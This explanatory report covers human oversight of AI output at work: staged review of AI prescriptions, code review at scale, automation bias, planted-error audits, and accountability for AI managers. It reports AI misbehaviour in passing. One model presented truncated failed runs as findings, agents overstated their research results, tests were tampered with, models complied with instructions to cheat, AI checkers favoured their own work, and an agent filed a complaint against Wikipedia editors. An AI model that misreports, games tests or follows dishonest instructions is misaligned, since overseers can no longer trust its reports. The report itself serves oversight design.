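| 1 | The first 100 | Approval of every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Review of every case after the AI has issued the prescription |
| 3 | Later patients | Review of a sample |

Published accounts differ on how many physicians review each prescription and how often reviews take place. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician per prescription in stage one, daily reviews in stage two and weekly samples in stage three. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's own post, describes two physicians independently reviewing each prescription in stage one, reviews "at least weekly" in stage two and a monthly sample of 10% in stage three. It adds that a physician in stage three also sees every case with a side effect or an escalation. With weekly reviews, a patient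 could use the wrong cream for several days before anyone noticed.

ABC News also lists the conditions for moving to the next stage. Physicians must agree with at least 95% of the AI's decisions, there must be no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

Setting the conditions in advance is sensible, but 100 patients are too few for a precise test. The company reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations so far. If the true agreement rate is 96% and each patient gets one prescription, the AI would miss the 95% target by chance about one time in five. An AI with a true rate of 92% would meet it almost one time in five. If none of the 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without serious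 harm, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%, which may be acceptable for acne creams but would not be for a blood thinner.

A target of 95% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians agree with each other. If two dermatologists choose different creams in 6% of cases, an AI that differs from them in 5% is doing as well as anyone could expect, but if they differ in only 1%, it is doing badly. In *Regulatory Relief Process*, its guidance for health pilots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI, next to a measured rate of disagreement between humans. Companies should also publish the date of each change of stage and the results that led to it. Having two physicians review each prescription independently, as in ABC News' account, would show how often physicians disagree with each other.

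Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that in Doctronic's renewal pilot, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI may renew drugs in that class on its own. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. Checking each class separately is useful because a good record with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence about antidepressants, just as a good record with appointment letters is weak evidence about letters on rent arrears.

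The person who decides to loosen review should not be someone who saves money by doing so. Doctronic charges patients $4 for a renewal, which can't pay for much of a physician's time, so the company has a strong reason to want fewer checks. For the acne pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties, including the state, to sign changes to the safety plan. Inside a firm, the manager whose budget pays for the reviewers could propose a change, and someone else could approve it.

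Many doctors doubt that even the state should loosen review yet. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about the renewal pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and wanted the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The American College of Physicians (ACP) urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is "clear, independently validated evidence" that they are safe. This demand is reasonable, since Doctronic's own physicians produced the early results. An employer can meet a similar demand by having people from another department recheck some approved items.

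Rules for tightening review are as important as rules for loosening it. A housing association might check 50 random letters a week and return to full review if two or more contain a serious error. If reviewers catch every error in the sample, this rule would trigger full review in about 72% of weeks when 5% of letters have serious errors, and in about 9% of weeks when only 1% do. A false alarm about every 11 weeks may be acceptable if it means noticing a real decline quickly. Review should also return to an earlier stage when the model is replaced with a new version, because the good record is based on the old version's work.

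### Reviewing code at AI volume

Software companies have the most AI output to review. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. A colleague who needed half an hour to read an engineer's daily output in 2024 would now need more than 22 hours at the same pace.

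Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI also wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code. This 88% figure and Anthropic's could both be true of the same company, because Anthropic counted who wrote the code and Google DeepMind counted whether a person was involved. Neither figure measures how carefully people read the code.

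At this volume, software has to do most of the checking. Automated tests run the code and compare the results with the expected ones, and scanners look for known security flaws. Suppose these catch 30 of the 50 errors in 1,000 changes, for a few cents each. That leaves 20 errors, or 2%, so in the earlier example it would no longer pay for people to check every change, though they should still read the riskiest 200, perhaps those that affect payments, logins or the deletion of customers' data. The remaining errors will probably be harder to find than those the software caught, so reviewers may catch fewer than 60% of them.

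The agent must not be able to change the tests it has to pass, since Gray Swan counts tampering with the scoring as a form of cheating. If the agent has a good reason to change a test, a person should review the change first. Reviews by a second AI model are cheap and probably worth having, but different models can make the same mistake, as they did with Andon Market's job applicant.

Human review is often more useful before the agent writes any code. An engineer can read a one-page plan in ten minutes and notice that the agent would store passwords in the wrong place. Finding that mistake later in 2,000 lines of finished code takes much longer, and by then other changes may depend on it. When the code is ready, the company can release it to 1% of users first and withdraw it automatically if errors rise, which limits the harm from anything the tests and reviewers missed.

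## Why reviewers miss errors, and what helps them

The break-even rule depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch, which was 60% in the examples so far. The real share can be much lower, even when reviewers are competent and want to do the job well. Researchers have studied several of the causes, and employers can find signs of most of them in their own review records.

### Trusting the machine

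*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. The housing clerk shows the first form if she approves a draft with the wrong date for the plumber's visit. She shows the second if a tenant reports a dripping tap and a smell of gas, the draft mentions only the tap, and she overlooks the gas too. The second form is harder to guard against because every sentence in the draft may be correct.

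The radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured the first form in a 2023 experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%.

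In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each review 44 job applications and decide whom to interview. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths, and the recruiters had to judge only mathematical ability, so every decision had a right answer. Some recruiters worked without help. The others got recommendations from one of three AIs and knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the other 32 counted towards a bonus of up to $20.

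| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI clearly spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI. The evidence that they also made better decisions is much weaker, though that finding is better known. The gap in correct decisions was about one percentage point, which chance could easily produce. It came close to statistical significance only on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Jason Collins quotes in a 2024 blog post, says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In fact, they did slightly better, though not significantly.

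Employers should be more troubled by another result in the table, for recruiters who had the 85% AI. Using their own judgement, these recruiters were right 74% of the time, but they would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They must therefore have overturned at least 11 correct recommendations in every 100, even though the experiment's title suggests that they trusted the AI too much. The AIs were prediction programs that predate current language models, so the exact figures are out of date, but the experiment shows that a reviewer can do harm by rejecting good work as well as by approving bad work.

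Dell'Acqua also models why a sensible person might stop checking. In the model, *C* is the effort of checking an item, as a fraction of what a correct decision is worth to the reviewer. The reviewer checks an item only if the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than *C*. Suppose *C* is 10% and a check always reveals the truth. If every item has a 12% chance of being wrong, the reviewer checks them all and no errors remain. If a better AI reduces the chance to 8%, the reviewer checks nothing and all the errors go through. This is the break-even rule from the reviewer's side. The employer's version counts the firm's or the tenant's losses from an error, but the reviewer may lose nothing when one gets through.

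### When errors are rare

People are also bad at finding what they seldom see. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for a tool, much as baggage screeners search for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Attention fades with time. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they performed worse after the first half hour.

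Reviewers therefore catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. Suppose a reviewer of 1,000 letters catches 60% of the errors when 5% of the letters are wrong, but only 30% when a new model lowers the error rate to 1%. The number of errors that reach tenants still falls from 20 to seven, so switching models was a good idea. But the reviewer now finds three errors instead of 30. If each check costs $4 and each error costs $200, the association spends $4,000 to save $600. If nobody measures the catch rate again, the association will also assume it is still 60% and believe that only four errors reach tenants.

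### Output that reads well

Before language models, a muddled report was a useful warning that its writer had not understood the subject. A model's mistakes come in the same tidy prose as its correct answers, so the reader loses that warning.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave AI models some of its own staff's work. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the write-up would have seen an interesting result, and would have had to open the failed runs to find out that they had been cut short.

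Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. They warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

Plausible answers misled highly trained people in an experiment with GPT-4, a 2023 model. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave management consultants a business problem chosen because the AI would probably get it wrong. Consultants with access to GPT-4 were about 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those without it. Current models would probably solve that problem, but the GPT-6 Astra episode suggests that newer models still make convincing mistakes on harder ones.

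People who were never appointed as reviewers also have to deal with poor AI work. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, use the word *workslop* for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Gizmodo quotes them as saying that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver". A colleague who receives a report like this has to interpret it, correct it or do the job again.

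The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in August and September 2025. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the past month, and each incident took about two hours to sort out. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that respondents estimated 15.4% of the content they saw at work was workslop.

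BetterUp puts the cost at $186 per employee a month and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, since $186 a month for all 10,000 would come to about $22 million a year. All of them rest on people's own estimates, and BetterUp sells training that it presents as a solution. The survey also doesn't show how much time the same people lost to bad memos that humans wrote. On the other hand, respondents could report only the workslop they noticed, so the 15.4% would leave out any report that was wrong but convincing.

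### Too little time

Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies government algorithms, points out that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). A 300-word letter takes over a minute to read at an ordinary pace, so if the clerk's records show that she approved one in eight seconds, she hasn't read it, let alone compared it with the repairs calendar.

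Extra time doesn't guarantee extra care, though. Dell'Acqua paid his recruiters for an hour, or more than 80 seconds per application, although a questionnaire took up some of that time. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 19 seconds per application.

### Lost skill

A reviewer has to know enough to recognise an error. If an AI writes all of a clerk's letters to tenants for three years, the clerk may forget which repairs tenants have to pay for, and a newer colleague may never learn. This is *deskilling*, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work.

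The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and an AI marks suspicious growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after. The doctors seem to have come to depend on the AI within weeks, but the researchers did not randomise the examinations, and the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas.

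A newer trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
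|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. So the doctors neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the AI.

The Norwegian result makes a large, rapid loss of skill less likely, but its margin of error for the experienced doctors still allows a smaller one, from 28% to about 23%. Those doctors had also used the AI for only about 180 examinations each, and a clerk could easily check that many letters in a week. For someone staffing a review team, deskilling over years remains a plausible danger, and neither study covers a period that long.

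### The cost of saying no

Reviewers sometimes approve work even when they see or suspect an error. If the clerk rejects a letter that turns out to be fine, she has delayed a reply and may have to explain why she thought she knew better than the system, whereas if she approves one that turns out to be wrong, everyone can see that the AI wrote it. A reviewer who wants to avoid trouble will therefore approve doubtful cases, even with enough time and skill to check them. The pressure is greater if the manager chose the software and is proud of it.

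This cause is hard to separate from automation bias, since both end in an approval. An employer can look for reviewers who comment on a problem but still approve the item, or for a drop in rejections after a manager complains about delays. It can also ask reviewers privately which approvals they regret.

### Warning signs in the records

None of the usual warning signs proves that reviewers are *rubber-stamping*, or approving output as a formality.

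| Sign | What may be wrong | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate near 100% | Reviewers accept whatever they get | The AI makes very few errors on this kind of item |
| Checks that last a few seconds | Nobody reads the item | The item is a single line |
| Missed test errors | Reviewers don't look, or don't know enough | The test errors were unrealistically obscure |
| Fewer errors caught late in the shift | Attention fades | The AI makes fewer errors in the items that arrive then |
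| One person makes most of the rejections | The others don't dare to object | That person gets the difficult items |

An approval rate is much more informative alongside an independent estimate of the error rate. If an audit finds that 5% of the AI's letters are wrong and the reviewer approves 99.5% of them, she caught at most a tenth of the errors, even if all her rejections were justified. If only 0.5% are wrong, the same approval rate could come from a perfect reviewer.

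### Whether adding a person improves the result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation.

People and AI together tended to do better than people alone when people were the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In one experiment, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 69%. A person who knows more than the AI can also tell more easily when to ignore it.

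The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, having a person approve the output will lower accuracy in a growing number of jobs. It is less clear how far this applies to the housing clerk, because most of the experiments asked people to make a decision with an AI's advice, and people and AI together did better in the few that involved creating something, such as a text. The dignity argument also supports involving a person in dismissals, even if an AI would make slightly fewer mistakes.

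In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms, and he argues that the evidence shows people mostly can't do this effectively. He argues that requiring oversight also makes matters worse, because an agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes. Nobody fixes the algorithm, and when it harms someone, the agency can blame the person overseeing it. Before an agency goes ahead, Green wants it to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and give the public a say.

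His warning is still relevant. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government AI.

The reply to Green is that some review does work. In a Pennsylvania county, staff who screened calls about possible child abuse saw a computer-generated risk score for each case. A technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. Staff could compare the score with their own information about each family. Sending people the cases where they are useful can also help, as in the photograph experiment by Fügener and colleagues.

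These examples weaken Green's claim about what people can do, but they support his demand for evidence. An employer should not count a reviewer as a safeguard until it has measured what share of errors the reviewer catches and how much correct work they reject. If the results are poor and don't improve, the employer should fix the AI or stop using it for that decision.

### Which remedies work

**Judging before seeing the AI's answer** has some of the best direct evidence. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs that made people think first, including one where they decided before the AI's suggestion appeared. People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they immediately got the suggestion with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so an employer should expect complaints.

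The method suits decisions with a few possible answers, such as whether to renew a prescription. It makes less sense for letters, since a clerk who wrote her own version first would gain nothing from the AI. Before opening the draft, she could instead write down the two or three facts that the reply must get right, such as the date and who pays. When reviewers record a first judgement, the employer can also see how often the AI changed their minds and whether those changes were correct.

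**Planted errors** measure the catch rate directly. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary luggage. The housing association could include one letter with a known mistake in every 20 and see whether the clerk stops it. She should know this happens but not when. The system must hold back any planted letter she approves so that no tenant receives it.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should help the clerk stay alert. Measuring her catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If she catches 12 of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. But a complete failure shows up quickly, because someone who normally catches 60% would miss five planted errors in a row only about 1% of the time. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, so the best source is the record of mistakes that earlier reviewers missed. If the employer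 uses the results to punish reviewers, the reviewers will look for the planted errors and neglect the rest.

**Caps on volume** give reviewers more time for each letter, since nobody can check 400 properly in a day. But participants in Dell'Acqua's experiment left time unused, which suggests that a cap isn't enough by itself. The employer can also require reviewers to use the source material, for example by having them copy the appointment time from the repairs calendar into a box before the approval button becomes active.

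**Rotation** is a sensible response to Mackworth's finding that attention fades, and it may also relieve boredom. A reviewer could check letters for half an hour and then do something else. If the other work includes writing some letters without AI, rotation could also protect skill. This is plausible but unproven, because neither colonoscopy study tested whether regular practice prevents a decline.

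**A second reviewer** helps less when both reviewers miss the same errors, as they usually do. If two people each catch 60% of errors and their misses are independent, they catch 84% together. But suppose half the errors are easy, so each reviewer catches 90% of them, and half are hard, so each catches 30%. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall, but together they catch only 75%. The second check then catches an extra 15% of errors, so with an error rate of 5% and a cost of $4 a check, it saves money only if an error costs more than about $533. It is better to reserve second reviews for serious cases, and to hide the first reviewer's decision so that it can't influence the second.

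**AI checkers** are cheap and don't get tired, but they are biased toward their own work. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a new round of its test on real staff work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

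An employer that asks a model to choose between its own draft and a colleague's could therefore end up with the worse one. A smarter model may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more advanced ones were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more.

The checker should therefore be a different model from the one that did the work, preferably from another company, and it should not be told who or what produced the item. A narrow question with a right answer, such as "Does the date in this letter match the calendar?", also gives the model less room to favor writing like its own than "Is this a good letter?" does. Where an ordinary program can compare the two dates, it costs less than a model and will not favor any style.

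The employer should give the AI checker the same planted errors as the human reviewers and compare what each misses. If the checker catches most wrong dates but few wrong promises, the reviewers can concentrate on the promises. The checker should flag problems for a person but not mark the remaining letters as safe, because people tend to accept one AI's approval of another's work without checking it.

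## Making someone answerable for what an AI manager decides

Reviewers will miss some bad instructions, and when one hurts somebody, the employer has to work out who answers for it. Suppose an industrial bakery uses an AI manager to assign work on the night shift. At 5:50 it tells a worker to clean the blades of a dough mixer by 6:00. Doing this safely takes 20 minutes, because she first has to cut the power and lock the switch. She leaves the power on to save time, knocks the start button and loses two fingers.

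A supervisor had approved the night's schedule, a list of 80 tasks. An outside vendor built the software, which estimates how long each task takes based on past shifts. Workers in a hurry had often skipped the lock, so the recorded time was ten minutes. The operations director had set the software to keep the mixers idle for as little time as possible.

| Person | What they knew | Could they have stopped it? | What they gained |
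|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | The power was on and ten minutes was too short | Yes, by refusing, but refusals lower her rating | She protected her rating |
| Supervisor | The task and its time, as one line among 80 | Yes, if she had noticed that line | Her shift met its target |
| Operations director | The goal, but not how the software pursued it | Yes, by setting a minimum time for cleaning | More bread from the same mixers |
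| Vendor | The tool copies past times, safe or not | Yes, by requiring a minimum time for dangerous tasks | The licence fee |

All four people could have prevented the injury and have an excuse for not doing so, but some excuses are better than others. The director didn't know that ten minutes was too short, but he could have found out by timing one safe cleaning. The worker knew the most about the danger but had the least freedom to act on it. An employer investigating a real accident can fill in the same table and, for each person who didn't know something, ask how hard it would have been to find out.

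### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. In his view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. This works for ordinary objects. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Users have control because they know what to expect, either from an operating manual or, with candles, from common knowledge.

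A machine that keeps learning soon behaves in ways its manual doesn't describe. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Such a lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias thought that society would not give up these machines and would therefore face a growing number of harms for which nobody could fairly be blamed. He didn't think a human checker would solve the problem in cases such as cancer diagnosis in remote areas, where people use the machine because no expert is available.

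The main objection is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine and can answer for that choice. A dog's owner can't predict which day it will bite, but is still responsible for letting it off the lead near children. The bakery's director couldn't have known which instruction would be unsafe, but he could have expected that some would be. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

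The objection succeeds in the bakery, where several people could have discovered the mistake. It is weaker if an employer has tested the software thoroughly and limited what it can do, and the software still does something nobody would have thought of. Blaming the director would then be unfair, but the worker would still have lost two fingers. Matthias notes that society spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. An employer can do something similar by promising to compensate anyone hurt while following the AI's instructions, without making them prove anyone was at fault.

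Money closes only part of the gap, though. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps. Roughly, there may be nobody to blame (culpability), nobody who can explain the decision to the people it affects (moral accountability), nobody who answers to the public (public accountability), and nobody who feels obliged to prevent the next accident (active responsibility). Even when no one deserves blame, the bakery can give the worker an explanation and put someone in charge of preventing a repeat.

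Matthias later put more emphasis on power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, somebody usually gets the blame whether or not they deserve it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

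One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two fairly junior pilots in control. They had mostly flown planes that needed monitoring more than steering. One of them pulled the nose up, which was the wrong response to a stall. Later, whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the stall warning came back on, because the plane's angle had returned to a range the computer treated as valid. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew ice could block these sensors and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

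The certification rules also made it easier to blame the pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so anything that goes wrong after the handover looks like human error.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

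The bakery's supervisor is in much the same position as that driver. Someone writing an accident report could truthfully say that she approved an unsafe task, but leave out that she had ten minutes to approve 80 tasks, or 7.5 seconds for each, and that her screen didn't show how long the lock takes. Elish describes a similar problem at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, partly because the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank.

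But the idea of a crumple zone can excuse people too easily. Operators do make avoidable mistakes, and Elish accepts that the Air France pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. Operators also don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits and headlines blamed the machine. The public heard about it almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. Elish's concept is also about public opinion rather than legal liability, so an employer can't use it to decide how much blame a supervisor deserves. It is still a good reason not to name anyone until the investigation is finished.

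Managers can also use software to avoid blame they do deserve. An Amazon manager did this by telling Faizal Dualeh that the machine had fired him.

### What counts as control

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about weapons that choose their own targets. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it precisely, in a way that also covers civilian machines. They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on affects what the machine does but doesn't really control it. They instead set two conditions for meaningful human control.

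Under the *tracking* condition, the system has to respond to the moral reasons that matter to people in the situation and to the facts behind those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if either changed. One example of failure is an image program that told wolves from huskies only by looking for snow in the background, and so would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The bakery's software had a similar fault, because it tracked how long cleaning had taken instead of how long safe cleaning takes. An employer can test for such faults by changing one fact at a time. If someone records that the mixer's lock is broken and the software still assigns the cleaning, it fails the test.

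The *tracing* condition requires that people can trace an outcome to at least one human who designed or operated the system. That person may be responsible because of a choice made well before the accident. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to control the car but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, users have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. On this account, much of the responsibility for the bakery accident comes from the director's decision to accept the software without checking its time estimates. If the vendor had hidden those estimates, it would share the responsibility.

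Deciding whose reasons the system has to track is difficult. The definition requires only that the reasons be human and relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about which ones qualify, and that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. If the director wants shorter breaks and the software reliably shortens them, it tracks his reasons. The test is therefore useful to workers only if their reasons count too, for instance because the employer agreed with them beforehand on what the software must respond to.

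### When a manager sets only a goal

The director set a goal, and the software turned it into instructions. He never told anyone to leave the power on. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine in this way. They showed 597 people ten die rolls each and paid them one cent for every point reported. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

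| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were almost the same.

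The 15% figure is close to the 14% that random choice would produce, since only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories. A quarter of the people who had to spell out every false report still asked for some cheating.

The researchers then had people write instructions in ordinary language, for either another person or a language model. About a quarter said they had asked for at least some cheating. In the die game, they didn't ask models to cheat significantly more often than they asked people. People and models differed more in how often they obeyed. People carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95% of them in the die game and 60% in a game about declaring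 income for tax.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are all old now. Newer models may refuse more often, though Gray Swan's figures suggest they still differ widely in how often they cheat. The most anyone could earn from the die game was 60 cents, and the participants were not managing staff. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people behave better in a different game, where everyone risks a loss unless the group contributes enough.

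Still, managers who set only a goal should worry about these results. They can benefit from a method they would have been ashamed to ask for, then honestly say they never asked for it. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-hailing algorithms that were given the goal of maximizing profit and urged drivers to relocate so that fares would rise artificially. A human dispatcher might have refused to pass on that instruction.

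An employer can reduce the problem by requiring managers to write down limits alongside each goal and sign both. The limits should be specific. When the researchers reminded the models that dishonesty violates fairness, most continued to cheat. In the die game, honesty became the most common response for three of the four models only after the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting rolls to the end of the user's instructions. "Never allow less than 20 minutes to clean a mixer" is therefore a better limit than "put safety first". An ordinary program can also enforce the 20-minute limit by blocking any instruction that breaks it.

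### How Wikipedia's editors limited a bot's authority

People can also change a system's limits after it is in use. In a study published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026, Nadine Kathrin Ostern, Jason Thatcher and three colleagues examined the 2010 introduction of ClueBot, a program that automatically removes vandalism from Wikipedia. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* describes the study. ClueBot caught about 70% of vandalism at the time, but it was also allowed to overrule human editors, and many of them objected.

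The researchers analysed weeks of public debate during the bot's approval. Editors couldn't change the bot themselves, but they could complain to the committee that decided what the bot was allowed to do, and the committee could go back to the developers. The developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. Error rates fell over time. Thatcher called the process a "bot-human-bot negotiation".

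Wikipedia's bot policy requires bots to get approval and use separate accounts, so anyone can see which edits a bot made. According to reframe[Tech], the bot ClueBot NG deletes edits and flags repeat offenders, but a human administrator blocks them from editing.

Employers can copy the committee more easily than the conditions that made it effective. Wikipedia's editors are volunteers, so complaining didn't put their income at risk, and they argued in public, where the developers couldn't easily ignore them. Editors can also restore a wrongly deleted edit in seconds, so an appeal after the event is usually good enough for an encyclopedia, but it can't undo an injury to a worker whose hand is caught in a mixer.

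*Psychological Reactance to the Algorithmic Management of Online Expressions* found that repeated moderation by bots is associated with stronger resistance, so workers whom the software often corrects may complain more. An employer should check whether the corrections were right before treating those workers as difficult. It should also allow only people to file appeals. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an AI agent that edited Wikipedia, was blocked and filed a conduct complaint against human editors.

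### Dividing up the duties

Whatever liability the law adds, a firm can assign most duties before anyone gets hurt. It should start by making one person answerable for each kind of decision the AI manager makes. At the bakery this should be the operations director, because he sets the goal and can change it. He can't read every instruction. If the software gives 40 people 15 instructions each per night, checking them at two minutes each would take 20 hours. He should answer for the goal, the limits and the rules about which instructions need a person's approval, and have fixed hours each week to check them. The supervisor should answer only for problems that her screen showed and that she had time to notice. Corbeels (2026), in *AI-Informed Dismissal*, uses the dismissal at Andon Market to ask who stays accountable. For a dismissal like that one, the named person should be whoever can turn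 down the AI's recommendation.

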